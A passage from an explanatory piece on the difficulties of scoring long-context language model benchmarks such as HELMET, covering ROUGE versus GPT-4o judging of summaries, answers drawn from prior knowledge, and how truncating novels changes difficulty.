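Summaries are even harder to score. A Mistral summary that repeated one sentence hundreds of times scored 12.3 on ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap, while GPT-4o's summaries of novels averaged about 17. Yen and colleagues therefore use GPT-4o to score summaries. It gave the repetitive summary zero, and its judgments agreed well with human ones in a small check.

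Models may also answer some questions from prior knowledge. Every model that Li and colleagues tested without any articles scored above zero. They argue that models read the text instead of relying on memory, because scores fall in longer contexts. The decline does show that the text matters, but remembered answers could still raise scores at every length.

A tester also cannot easily adjust the difficulty of a real document. HELMET shortens a novel by cutting off the end, which may remove the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on long-document questions rose from 35.5 at 8,000 tokens to 59.6 at 128,000, probably because the longer versions contained more of the evidence.

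Some of HELMET's tasks recover part of this control while using real material. They replace the names in novels, use questions about obscure subjects, and turn category labels into arbitrary numbers so that a model has to learn them from the examples. However, a model may still recognise a novel's plot after the names are changed.
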